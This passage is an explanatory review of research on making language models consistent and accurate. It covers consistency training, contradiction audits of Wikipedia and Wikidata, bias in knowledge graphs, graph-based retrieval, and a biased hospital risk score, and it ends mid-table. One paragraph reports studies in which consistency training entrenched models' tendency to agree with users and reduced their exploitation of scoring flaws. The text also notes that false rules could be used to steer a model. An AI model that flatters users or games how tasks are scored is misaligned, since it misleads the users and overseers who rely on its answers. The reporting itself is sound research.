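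A model could be perfectly consistent in this test by answering "unknown" to every question, because "unknown" makes no claim that could conflict with another answer. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of "unknown" answers changed by less than 1 percentage point. The repairs were therefore not simply replacing answers with "unknown", but many of them must have restored consistency without producing the right answer. The translation into logic also introduced some errors. It was accurate in about 93 percent of the 100 cases checked.

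### Building the rules into training

A solver has to run every time the model answers. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead fine-tuned models with a penalty for breaking the rules:

penalty = −ln(probability that the answers obey the rule)

If a model gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 and "fish" 0.6, and the two answers are independent, it accepts both with probability 0.54. It therefore satisfies the rule with probability 0.46, which makes the penalty 0.78. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same penalty. Training on this rule alone mainly lowers the smaller probability, so the model can make the same mistake as the solver. To avoid this, the researchers also trained the models on some known facts.

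They trained Macaw on the BeliefBank rules and facts about seven animals and plants, then tested it on the other 85. The test differs somewhat from the original, so the scores are not directly comparable.

| Version of Macaw | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81% | 83% |
| No further training, with an external solver | 91% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned on the facts alone | 3% | 72% |
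| Fine-tuned on the same facts with the rules | 96% | 99% |

Most of the training statements were false, so the version trained on statements alone learned to reject almost everything. Its answers still satisfied 72 percent of the rules that applied. The rules helped most when the training set was small. With a much larger set, ordinary fine-tuning did as well or slightly better.

A model can also be accurate while contradicting itself. Calanzone and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 7B on implications and known facts, which raised its F1 score from 27 to 98 percent. But the model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation, such as "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird", 99 percent of the time. Adding rules about negation reduced this to 18 percent but lowered the F1 score to 75 percent. Training on negation rules alone made the answers more consistent and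 slightly less accurate than those of the original model. The researchers warn that training on incorrect rules can do harm, and that someone could deliberately use false rules to steer a model.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports a similar gap between consistency and accuracy in specialised prediction programs. Adding a penalty of this kind raised consistency from 6 percent to about 90 percent on one task, while average accuracy across tasks hardly changed. Accuracy improved most on heavily constrained tasks such as sudoku. That makes sense because a sudoku's rules and starting numbers allow only one solution, so a fully consistent answer has to be correct, whereas the rules about swallows allow many consistent answers, most of them false.

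Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for consistency much more widely, including between answers to users with different opinions. They would add a consistency score to the usual training goal, because a model trained for consistency alone might learn to give vague answers that never conflict. Developers can often check consistency without knowing the right answers, but for the same reason this training can reinforce a consistent fault. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. Consistency training reduced some of the less stable faults, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but strengthened the tendency to agree with the user.

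### When the contradictions disappear

All these methods work only when a model's answers contradict one another, which now happens less often with the strongest models, at least when they answer the same question repeatedly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models gave the same answer five times out of five on 89 to 95 percent of questions from the American law school admission test. When they were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer every time. A majority vote corrected only 18 of GPT-5's answers to 1,037 questions. Small models contradicted themselves far more often, and voting helped them more.

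Consistency also gives little indication of which model to trust. In a small test with 48 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 repeated its answers more reliably than two smaller Claude models. Opus's most common answer was right for 58 percent of the questions, compared with 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference of about two questions.

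Asking related questions can still expose mistakes that repeating the same question misses, as Gu and Chen's reworded logic questions did. It doesn't work when the answers all follow from the same false premise.

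## Contradictions and gaps in Wikipedia and its knowledge graph

Developers can also look for contradictions in the training data. Wikipedia is an obvious place to start, because they train models on its text and often use it to check models' answers. A model that has learned a mistake from Wikipedia may pass the check. An audit can look for articles that contradict one another, but it has to look for gaps separately because they cause no contradictions.

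### Finding a claim that conflicts with another

Fact-checking programs usually stop when they find one passage that supports a claim, but a search for contradictions has to continue. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who received the dukedom of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. A program that stopped after finding the correct date would miss the table.

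The researchers built a system called CLAIRE that uses a language model to find such conflicts. It starts with a short statement containing a single fact and searches Wikipedia for related passages, retrieving 15 for each query. It checks them for conflicts and chooses the next search based on what it has found, for up to ten steps. It can also gather details to tell apart people or things with the same name, or have the model explain an unfamiliar subject, such as tie-break rules in tennis. Finally, it scores how likely the statement is to conflict with something else in Wikipedia, from 0 to 1, and shows the evidence. CLAIRE does not resolve the conflicts it detects, so an editor still has to consult the original sources.

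Eight experienced Wikipedia editors tried CLAIRE as a browser extension. Each spent 30 minutes on one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They identified 64.7 percent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven of the eight felt more confident using it. They complained mainly about its speed, false alarms and interface. The trial was small, and all the articles came from a set of ten that the researchers knew contained several contradictions, so the benefit could differ on a typical article.

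### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani and colleagues estimated how common contradictions are by running CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the sample, conflicted with something else in the encyclopedia. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers put the overall rate between 1.6 and 5.0 percent, which would mean 38 million to 122 million facts. The true rate may be higher because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

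The share of facts that are false could be higher or lower than this figure, since a single wrong date can conflict with correct dates in several articles, and some false claims conflict with nothing. The researchers report higher figures for individual subjects, from 5.6 percent for mathematics to 17.7 percent for history. Even the lowest of these is above the overall average, so they can't be rates of confirmed contradictions.

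Contradictions in Wikipedia also affect the tests built from it. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test, 7.3 percent of the claims marked as supported conflict with other evidence in Wikipedia. So do 4.0 percent of the examples in AmbigQA, a set of questions whose answers are supposed to be unambiguous. A model could lose marks on these tests for giving an answer from a different article.

The researchers also used CLAIRE to build a dataset called WikiCollide. They took passages from the 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider most important, split them into 89,300 facts, and used a simpler program to select those most likely to conflict with other text. Human annotators reviewed the evidence for 955 facts and labelled 331 of them, or 34.7 percent, as contradictory. This share is far above 3.3 percent because the researchers selected facts that were likely to conflict.

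In WikiCollide, 54.7 percent of the contradictions involve numbers, and 23 percent of the total involve numbers that differ by only one unit. In one numerical contradiction, an article gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while the birth date in his own article would make him 34. Another 17.5 percent are logical contradictions, 10.6 percent come from different definitions of a term, and 7.9 percent concern dates, durations or the order of events. Some conflicts only appear when a reader combines several articles. For example, one article dates the first readable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second identifies the sentence as the inscription on a seal from a particular tomb, and a third dates that seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

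Without human help, CLAIRE correctly classified 69.3 percent of the facts in WikiCollide's test set. A program that called every fact consistent would have gotten about 59 percent right. Given one contradictory fact and one consistent fact, CLAIRE gave the contradictory one the higher score about 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a simpler system that searched once and then judged the results. These figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better. The test is harder than checking random facts because the researchers had already removed obviously consistent ones.

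CLAIRE raised many of its false alarms when it confused people who shared a name, compared figures from different years, or treated a Japanese album title and its English translation as conflicting claims. It also mistook differences in belief for contradictions, but articles about two people can report opposite beliefs about the shape of the Earth without contradicting each other. In the random sample, 21 of the 44 flagged facts were not confirmed as contradictions, so a developer who deleted every flagged fact would remove many correct ones.

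### Comparing articles with Wikidata

Volunteers edit both Wikipedia and its companion knowledge graph, Wikidata. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, July 2026) compares the two, using 2,870 questions from existing tests whose answers came from Wikipedia's tables and the text around them. The paper's system, Kontrast, uses a language model to translate each question into a database query, then runs the query on Wikidata. It compares Wikidata's answer with Wikipedia's using simple rules and passes unclear cases to a second language model.

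With the largest of three Qwen models writing the queries, Kontrast could compare answers for about 1,340 questions.

| Result | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 38.6% | "George II" and "George II of Great Britain" |
| Wikidata more detailed | 11.3% | Release dates by country for *Chariots of Fire*, where Wikipedia's answer gives only 1981 |
| Wikipedia more detailed | 9.4% | Seven actors in a film, where Wikidata's answer gives one |
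| Different points in time | 2.0% | The finales of two different seasons of a television series |
| Different answer | 38.7% | Dakar's elevation as 22 metres or 10 metres |

Of the answers, 61.4 percent did not fully match, but Wei and colleagues did not measure how many of these were true errors. Differences in detail account for 20.7 percentage points and differences in time for 2.0. The remaining 38.7 points are a mix of real contradictions, badly translated queries and facts that Wikidata cannot express. Even the two elevations for Dakar may both be right, if they refer to different places in the city.

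Poor translation explains some of the mismatches, because they totalled 68.4 percent with the smallest model, which used the same version of Wikidata. In other cases, Wikidata lacked the right kind of statement. When asked who was fastest in the first semi-final of the men's 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics, Kontrast returned Usain Bolt, who won the final, because Wikidata did not distinguish the two semi-finals. One person checked 80 of the comparisons and agreed that every label described the difference between the two answers, but did not check whether either answer was true.

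More than half of the original questions are missing from the table, mostly because the query failed or returned nothing. Some of these failures are due to gaps in Wikidata, which has entries for the television series *Decoupled* and its director, for example, but no link between them. The researchers could not count these gaps automatically, because a missing fact and a faulty query can both produce an empty result.

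### How social bias enters a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph without contradictions can still represent some groups of people poorly. In *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, Kraft and Usbeck (2022) reviewed 18 publications on social bias in knowledge graphs and traced the bias to several stages of the graphs' construction.

Some of the bias in Wikipedia comes from the people who write the entries. Most are white men, and their interests affect which people and places get an entry. At the time of the review, about 70 percent of the people in Wikidata were male and 20 percent female, with no gender recorded for most of the rest. Editors' beliefs also affect which facts they consider settled. When the researcher Gianluca Demartini asked online contributors for a factual answer to whether Catalonia is part of Spain, their replies differed widely. He recommended asking contributors for evidence and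 recording their backgrounds, so that others could trace the source of a bias.

Another source is the ontology, the rules that determine what types of entities and relations a graph can contain. Its designers decide how many people someone can be married to, or whether to classify a person as a terrorist or a protester. If the graph has no relation for a certain kind of fact, editors can't record it. In one medical system that the survey describes, gaps in the ontology led to under-reporting of race-related incidents.

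Programs that extract facts from text can add bias. One widely used program made more mistakes when labelling women's names than men's, and another identified marriages more reliably for men, even though its data contained more examples of married women. The text is also selective, because people tend to write about what is unusual. A graph built from such text may be accurate about each person in it but misleading about people in general. In Wikidata, the most common occupation was researcher, a job that only about 2 percent of people in the United States have.

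Even accurate data can mislead, as with the link between nurses and women. A program that learns that every US president has been male may treat being male as a job requirement. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that knowledge graphs can serve as records of historical facts but are unsuitable for inferring many human characteristics.

### Whether added knowledge makes a model neutral

Some researchers have tried to make language models more accurate by training them on knowledge graphs. In *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, Kraft and Soulier (2024) dispute the assumption that this also makes the models more objective. They argue that many engineers treat knowledge as independent of the people who produce it, and so see bias as a problem in web text but not in curated facts. As an example, they cite a Google blog post that described knowledge graphs as factual because of their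 trusted sources and human editors.

Their objection draws on feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy that studies how social position affects what people can know and who is believed. The philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguishes two kinds of injustice. In the first, prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker too little credibility. In the second, society lacks the concepts to describe a group's experience, as when women had no term for sexual harassment. Kraft and Soulier argue that on Wikipedia and Wikidata the first contributes to the second. A 2023 report by the projects' parent organisation found that 13 percent of active editors were women. New women editors are more likely to have their work reversed, and some editors have faced harassment and death threats. When these editors leave or have their contributions rejected, what they know is less likely to enter the encyclopedia.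 A model trained on Wikidata then inherits the gap, while the word "knowledge" in "knowledge graph" makes the result seem more trustworthy.

Estimates of the gender imbalance among Wikipedia's editors vary, but *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) reports that no later research has overturned the finding that most editors are men.

In a preliminary experiment, Kraft and Soulier also compared RoBERTa, an early language model, with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two versions of it that incorporate Wikidata. They used three tests that measured stereotypes and one in which the models had to complete facts, such as a person's birthplace.

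| Measure | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped sentence preferred (50% is neutral) | 58.7% | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| StereoSet score (100 is ideal) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Strength of stereotyped associations (0 is none) | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Facts about women completed correctly | 12.7% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Facts about men completed correctly | 19.4% | 18.8% | 21.0% |

On two of the stereotype tests, Wikidata made almost no difference, and on the third it improved one model's results and worsened the other's. All three models did worse on facts about women. The questions about women may have been harder, but all three models answered the same ones, so the comparison still shows that adding Wikidata left most of the gap in place. The experiment shows that adding a graph doesn't automatically remove bias, but the models are very small and old by current standards, so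 it provides little evidence about today's chatbots or about systems that look up facts when they answer.

### Counting what is missing

One reply to this argument is that a graph's gaps are at least easier to measure than those in ordinary text. A program can search Wikidata for every mathematician and count how many are women, whereas web pages have no standard place to record a person's gender or occupation.

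*Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) examined the entries for all 6.5 million people in Wikidata in August 2026. Among people with a recorded gender, women made up 28.7 percent overall, 10.1 percent of mathematicians and 11.2 percent of physicists. Western Europe and North America have 14 percent of the world's population but accounted for about 53 percent of the citizenship statements. Only 38 percent of people had a recorded citizenship, and 1.2 percent had a recorded ethnicity.

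These counts need interpretation. Kronk found that just 2.5 percent of the birthplaces the program could classify were rural, but it could not classify about half a million others, often because they lacked coordinates. If villages are more likely than cities to lack coordinates, the true rural share is higher. An equal split between men and women is not always the right standard either, because women did not make up half of past mathematicians. Editors may also have good reasons, such as privacy, to leave out a living person's ethnicity or sexual orientation.

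A count of entries doesn't show how much each one contains. Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, scored Wikidata entries on six measures, including how specific their facts are, how many languages they cover and how well referenced they are. They classed 48 percent of the Brazilian oil paintings they studied as thinly described, compared with none of the French ones. With six separate scores, editors can see whether a group of entries mainly needs references, translations or more detailed facts.

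Wikidata's format also helps with tracing. Each statement can have its own references, along with qualifiers such as a start date or a country. An entry can also give several values for the same property, so editors can record conflicting claims and their sources instead of choosing one. But many references are of little use for checking a fact. Nwachukwu and colleagues exclude references that only record that a statement came from Wikipedia or a related project. Some of the matching answers that Kontrast found may have been copied from Wikipedia in this way, in which case they are not independent confirmation.

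An auditor can use references to trace only facts that are in the graph. To find people who have no entry, the auditor needs an outside list, such as a university's staff directory. That list may also have gaps, just as web crawls miss some publishers and languages.

### Measuring what a model leaves out or invents

Researchers can also use a graph to examine a model's output, by asking the model to reconstruct part of the graph and comparing the two. In March 2026, Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on a single model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini. The model had to answer from memory, without searching. The comparison gives two measures:

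invented share = items only in the model's graph ÷ all items in the model's graph

omitted share = items only in the reference graph ÷ all items in the reference graph

The first task was to reconstruct 30 headings from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*, with their word lists and cross-references. The model's graph contained 1,066 items, of which 1,005, or 94.3 percent, were not in the reference graph. The other 61 matched about 2 percent of the 2,708 items in the reference. Yet the two graphs had a similar shape, with 28 and 29 clusters of linked words, so the model had reproduced the general form of a thesaurus but little of this one's content. "Invented" is a harsh word for some of the errors, because the model often supplied a modern word with a related meaning.

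The second task used Wikidata's entries for 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The model's answers matched Wikidata for 58.5 percent of the citizenships it gave, 25.8 percent of the birth dates and 9.2 percent of the people who had influenced each philosopher. Boudourides also reports that the model invented more than 93 percent of its answers in every category, which contradicts the citizenship result. The 93 percent figure may describe only the answers that did not match.

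In the third task, the model had to list the references in 50 papers about COVID-19. The papers had 654 references, but the model produced only 53, and none for 36 of the papers. It omitted about 92 percent, or more if some of the 53 were wrong. Few people could list a paper's references from memory either, so the result is mainly a reason to give models access to a database for this kind of work. A newer or larger model might also do better.

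This method works best when the reference is complete, as a printed thesaurus or a paper's list of references should be, but Wikidata is incomplete. If its editors have not recorded who influenced a philosopher, the method can count a correct name as invented. Boudourides reduced this problem by also checking answers against DBpedia, but DBpedia takes its facts from Wikipedia and probably has many of the same gaps.

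Question-and-answer tests can have similar gaps. *On Knowledge in AI* (Kraft, 2025) describes an analysis of 20 popular datasets for testing question answering and reading comprehension. Several contained disproportionately many male, Christian and Western subjects. A model that does poorly on questions about other people can still score well on such a test, because few of the questions are about them.

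## Knowledge graphs that supply evidence when a model answers

A knowledge graph can also supply facts while a model answers, without further training. Ordinary retrieval puts the passages that best match a question in the prompt. Graph retrieval first uses a language model to turn the text into triples, which a program joins into a graph. The search then follows links from one entity to the next. This should help with questions that need facts from several documents, such as who designed the bridge that carries a certain railway line.

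The supplied text may disagree with what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* gives the example of Argentina, the men's football world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that match needs newer text to name Spain as the champions. Retrieved documents can also disagree with one another. A graph that settles either kind of conflict may make the answer more accurate, or it may only replace one source with another.

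### When models follow the supplied text

*Memory vs. Context?*, from September 2026, tested 31 models with prompts that made a false claim, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about it. Larger models generally kept to the memorised answer more often. Seventeen of the models also kept to it more often when asked about countries that people write about a lot, which suggests that common claims in the training data are harder to override. The largest model tested, Qwen3 32B, showed no such pattern. Some small models followed the prompt only because they had never learned the fact.

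Models' reliance on memory also depended on factors that had little to do with evidence. Training after pretraining increased it by an average of 21 percentage points in the standard chat versions of Mistral's Ministral models and reduced it by 13 points in Qwen3 models. Rewording the question changed one model's reliance on memory by at least 80 points. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of Pythia 2.8B's answers that followed the claim from 29 to 93 percent, although similar padding had the opposite effect on some other models. A fluent passage elaborating on the false claim made all 31 models more likely to repeat it.

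### How TruthfulRAG uses a model's uncertainty

Liu, Shang and Zhang (2025), in *TruthfulRAG*, describe a system that uses a graph to settle conflicts between retrieved text and a model's memory. The answering model first reads the text and extracts triples, with short descriptions of the entities and relations. A program then finds the entities and relations in the graph that best match the question. Starting from each of these entities, it collects paths of up to two links and scores them:

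score = α × share of the key entities on the path + β × share of the key relations on the path

The numbers α and β set how much each share counts. The program keeps the ten best paths and measures how each one affects the model's uncertainty. It uses entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and rises as the model spreads its probability over more tokens:

entropy = −sum of p × log₂ p, averaged over the tokens in the answer

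change = entropy with the path − entropy without it

The system gives the model only the paths that raise entropy by more than a threshold, which is 1 for two of the three models tested and 3 for the other. This assumes that a path that makes the model less certain probably contradicts something it has learned.

Suppose a model assigns a 97 percent probability to the bridge having opened in 1931 and 3 percent to 1932. If the date is a single token, its entropy is about 0.2 bits. A path that gives the date as 1932 might leave the model divided equally among four dates, which raises the entropy to 2 bits, so the system keeps the path. But if the path raises the probability of 1932 to 97 percent and leaves 3 percent on 1931, the entropy is 0.2 bits again. By this formula, the system would discard the path because the change is zero, since entropy measures how certain the model is but not which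 answer it favors. A path that only adds confusion could also pass the filter.

The researchers compared the system with five alternatives on four sets of questions. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 18.6% | 18.9% | 15.2% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 68.6% | 68.8% | 62.2% |
| KRE (special prompts) | 49.5% | 72.7% | 68.8% |
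| COIECD (adjusts how the model picks tokens) | 54.2% | 70.4% | 63.3% |
| FaithfulRAG (model compares its memory with the text) | 76.5% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| TruthfulRAG | 78.8% | 78.3% | 81.3% |

TruthfulRAG beat ordinary retrieval by 10 to 19 points but FaithfulRAG by only 0.2 to 2.3 points. Most of the gain over ordinary retrieval was possible without the graph. On questions about recent news, GPT-4o-mini scored 67.3 percent with ordinary retrieval, 83.2 percent with the uncertainty filter alone, 84.1 percent with the graph alone and 85.0 percent with both. With this model, the full system took 35 to 45 seconds per question, while ordinary retrieval took less than a second.

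### Which side the answer key takes

These scores measure truth only if the answer key is true. One of the four datasets, FaithEval, deliberately includes passages that contradict known facts. Two others are versions of the question sets MuSiQue and SQuAD that contain text that conflicts with what models learned in training. In an example from MuSiQue, the supplied passage places the Mexican city of Nuevo Laredo in the state of Sinaloa. The city is in Tamaulipas, but Liu and colleagues describe the system's answer, "Sinaloa", as accurate.

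The scores without documents support the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini answered 68.7 percent of the SQuAD questions correctly from memory in a version without conflicts, but only 11.2 percent in the version with them. The answer key for the second version probably often followed the passage where it contradicted the facts, since a gap in the model's knowledge is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Much of the reported improvement therefore reflects the model replacing its memory with the supplied text.

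The fourth dataset, RealtimeQA, contains the recent news questions. Newer text is more likely than a model's memory to be right about recent news, so the gains on this dataset are better evidence that the answers improved. But the system doesn't check whether the retrieved text is true. If all the documents came from one government's media, as in the experiment on disputed territories, the system could make a model follow that government's position more closely.

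For *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) collected 920 pairs of documents that gave opposite answers to yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. They used scientific evidence as an independent standard for the correct answers. The study shows how good or bad evidence affects a model's answers, though it did not involve graphs.

| Model | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
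|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3 8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |

A correct document helped three of these four models, and an incorrect one hurt all of them. The prompt included an instruction to answer from the supplied text, so part of the damage came from following it. The right answer was "no" in 73.5 percent of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten every model given an incorrect document.

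When GPT-4o received both documents, its accuracy depended heavily on which came first. Llama did worse with a correct document than with none. Meditron3, a version of the same Llama model fine-tuned for medicine, outperformed it in every comparison, so what a model learns in training still matters when it is given evidence.

### Changing the graph but not the question

A correct answer does not show whether the model used the graph or its memory. In *GRACE*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking each of 4,028 questions with five versions of the same graph. Each question had four answer options, including "insufficient information". The example in the table is "Which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris?" The scores are for RAPTOR, the most accurate of four existing retrieval systems tested, with a Qwen model choosing the answers.

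| Version of the graph | What it contains | Answer counted as right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Links from Paris to France to the euro | Euro | 62.2% |
| Broken | One necessary link is missing | Insufficient information | 52.6% |
| Similar distractors | The French franc, as a former currency | Euro | 56.3% |
| Well-connected distractors | Extra links to Berlin, Europe and the EU | Euro | 55.9% |
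| Swapped | The franc in place of the euro | French franc | 40.5% |

The model did much worse when the swapped graph contradicted the real answer, which suggests it got some of the intact questions right from memory. The swapped version deliberately rewards a false answer. As Pham and colleagues note, it measures agreement with the supplied evidence, not truth, so a higher average over all five versions doesn't mean a system gives more true answers.

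To help the Qwen model use the graph, a small separate network scored how relevant each fact was, and the model received these scores along with the whole graph. Accuracy rose from 62.8 to 69.0 percent on intact graphs but fell from 55.4 to 47.4 percent on broken ones. With one link missing, the remaining facts still looked relevant, and their scores made the model more likely to answer.

A second check for whether the whole graph contained enough information to support an answer raised accuracy on broken graphs to 67.9 percent. This is useful for data with gaps, but about 99 percent of the broken graphs contained an entity labelled "Unknown", so the network may have learned to detect that label rather than the missing link. The network also gave no answer to some questions that the graph did support.

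Like any text in a prompt, the graph does not change the model, so a model that answers 1932 with the graph may go back to 1931 when the program retrieves nothing. Pham and colleagues tested a program that decided from the question alone whether to search. One version skipped 68 percent of the searches and scored almost 10 points lower on swapped graphs than a system that always searched.

An editor can correct a triple immediately without changing the model, while retraining may leave traces of the old claim. But the model's flaws can still affect the result. In TruthfulRAG, for example, the same model that may have learned a false date also extracts the triples meant to correct it.

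### Finding a conflict between two documents

In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) used a knowledge graph to test whether models notice conflicts between documents. They took small groups of connected facts from Wikidata5M, a collection of about 20 million triples, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write new triples that contradicted some of them. People removed trivial and incoherent cases, and another model turned the original and new triples into passages, producing 1,080 conflicting pairs.

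In 588 of the pairs, the conflict appears only after several steps of inference. In one, the original fact is that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the municipality of Novo Jardim. In the altered version, Tocantins borders the state of Mato Grosso, and Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. Neither statement directly denies the original fact, so to see the conflict a reader has to realise that a municipality belongs to only one state.

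| Model | Detected a conflict | Located every conflict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.9% | 37.9% |
| o1 | 68.1% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.9% | 17.4% |
| Average | 64.5% | 40.5% |

Every model was better at detecting a conflict than at locating it. When a pair contained more conflicts, models detected conflict more easily but had more trouble finding every instance. Conflicts that required several steps were harder both to detect and to locate. Locating a conflict matters for repair, because a program that detects only that two passages disagree cannot identify which claim to check.

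Every pair contained a conflict, so a model that always reported one would have scored 100 percent on detection. That may have favoured GPT-4o-mini over o1, which often answered "no conflict" when a case was ambiguous. Llama gave no answer in 47 percent of its runs, and its high detection score covers only the runs it answered. The models were not asked which passage was true. They date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

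### Contradiction, change and detail

Some pairs of triples look contradictory but can both be true. *MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes three kinds of conflict while building a graph and repairs each differently.

| Kind of conflict | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Isaac Newton was born in 1643, or in 1645 | Compare the source passages and discard one date |
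| Change over time | Donald Trump is president, and so is Joe Biden | Add details that separate the terms of office |
| Difference of detail | A man was born in Shanghai, and in China | Keep both, with separate relations for city and country |

The system searches the graph for facts that resemble each new triple. When it finds a possible conflict, it fetches the original passages and has a language model judge them. This preserves information that a simple vote would lose, but the model must still identify the kind of conflict correctly, which can be difficult. For example, Newton was born on 25 December 1642 by the calendar then used in England, which is 4 January 1643 by the modern one. A system that treated the two years as a contradiction would discard a correct date.

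Settling conflicts seems to help moderately. When Wu and colleagues removed this step, accuracy fell from 69.4 to 67.0 percent on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. In *HVM-GraphRAG*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) removed a similar step from their system, and scores fell by 1.7 to 3.4 points on three other question sets. But when Wu and colleagues gave their finished graph to four other retrieval systems, the average accuracy of each rose by less than 1 point. All these scores measure how often the final answer is right, so they don't show how often the system settled a conflict correctly.

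Building a graph can also make retrieval worse. In a medical test that Wu and colleagues describe, one graph system retrieved 84 percent of the necessary evidence, compared with 72 percent for ordinary retrieval, but scored 39 percent for relevance, compared with 63 percent. On questions about scientific papers, He and colleagues found that a version of Microsoft's GraphRAG answered 24.0 percent correctly, compared with 38.1 percent for simple keyword search.

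Wu and colleagues' system filters out irrelevant facts by keeping a type of fact, such as a drug treating a disease, only if that type occurs often enough in the documents. This removes trivia, such as one patient's preference for tea, but it could also remove an important fact of an unusual type. If only one document mentions a bridge closing for repairs, the closure might never enter the graph.

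### What text loses when it becomes triples

All these systems depend on the quality of their triples. *KGCQual* (2026) says this quality varies widely when programs extract the triples, and that developers lack a good way to check, sentence by sentence, whether the triples preserve the meaning of the text. TruthfulRAG's worked example contains an error in a triple. The graph links a stadium in Nuevo Laredo to the Toros, a basketball team, but the link's description says that the Tecolotes, a baseball team, play there.

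A triple can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a document says a bridge opened to trains in 1931 and to cars in 1932. If a program records only (bridge, opened, 1931) and (bridge, opened, 1932), it creates a contradiction that was not in the text. Cautious wording is just as easy to lose. One scientific source in HealthContradict says caffeine "might promote" weight loss, which could become (caffeine, promotes, weight loss).

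Some newer systems therefore store more than three items per fact. *AutoOntic* (2026) prompts its extraction model to attach qualifiers to triples, as Wikidata's editors do. *ATOM* (2025) adds start and end dates. It turns a statement that someone is no longer a company's chief executive into an end date for the original fact, so the two statements don't conflict.

Dates can introduce errors too. *Time is Not a Label* (2026) instructs a model to record a bare year as the first day of that year, so "1931" becomes 1 January 1931. If another document gives 14 May 1931, a program may treat the two as different dates. When a text gives a date without a year, the model must use the year in which the text was observed. That is reasonable for fresh news, but it could give the wrong year for an old report that resurfaces, like the one about United Airlines' bankruptcy.

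A relation can disappear even when every step works as intended. *LLM-based Atomic Propositions help weak extractors* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that places the village of Šafov in a district, a region and the Czech Republic. The program splits it into triples that link the village to the district, the district to the region and the region to the country. No triple links Šafov directly to the Czech Republic, so a search has to follow three links to recover what the sentence stated outright, but TruthfulRAG's paths stop after two.

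*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) is more cautious. It discards any extracted fact that it cannot match to a quotation from the source, and it orders conflicting facts by time only when the text gives enough evidence. If the evidence implies a circular order, the system leaves the facts unordered instead of assuming that the most recent one is right. A quotation can show that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be false.

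## A hospital risk score trained on medical costs

Training a model on accurate, consistent records can still produce biased scores. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports an example in software that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs, and hospitals treated its scores as a measure of medical need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

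The costs were real, and a seriously ill patient can have a low bill, so a search for contradictions like the one in BeliefBank would have found nothing to repair. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with other evidence of patients' health.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The extra care came from programs that give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and more appointments. Each place is expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets one. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

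This software used a year of insurance records to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Its inputs included age, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others who scored above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs and scores and knew what it was trained to predict. They also had later health records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

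| Comparison at equal scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
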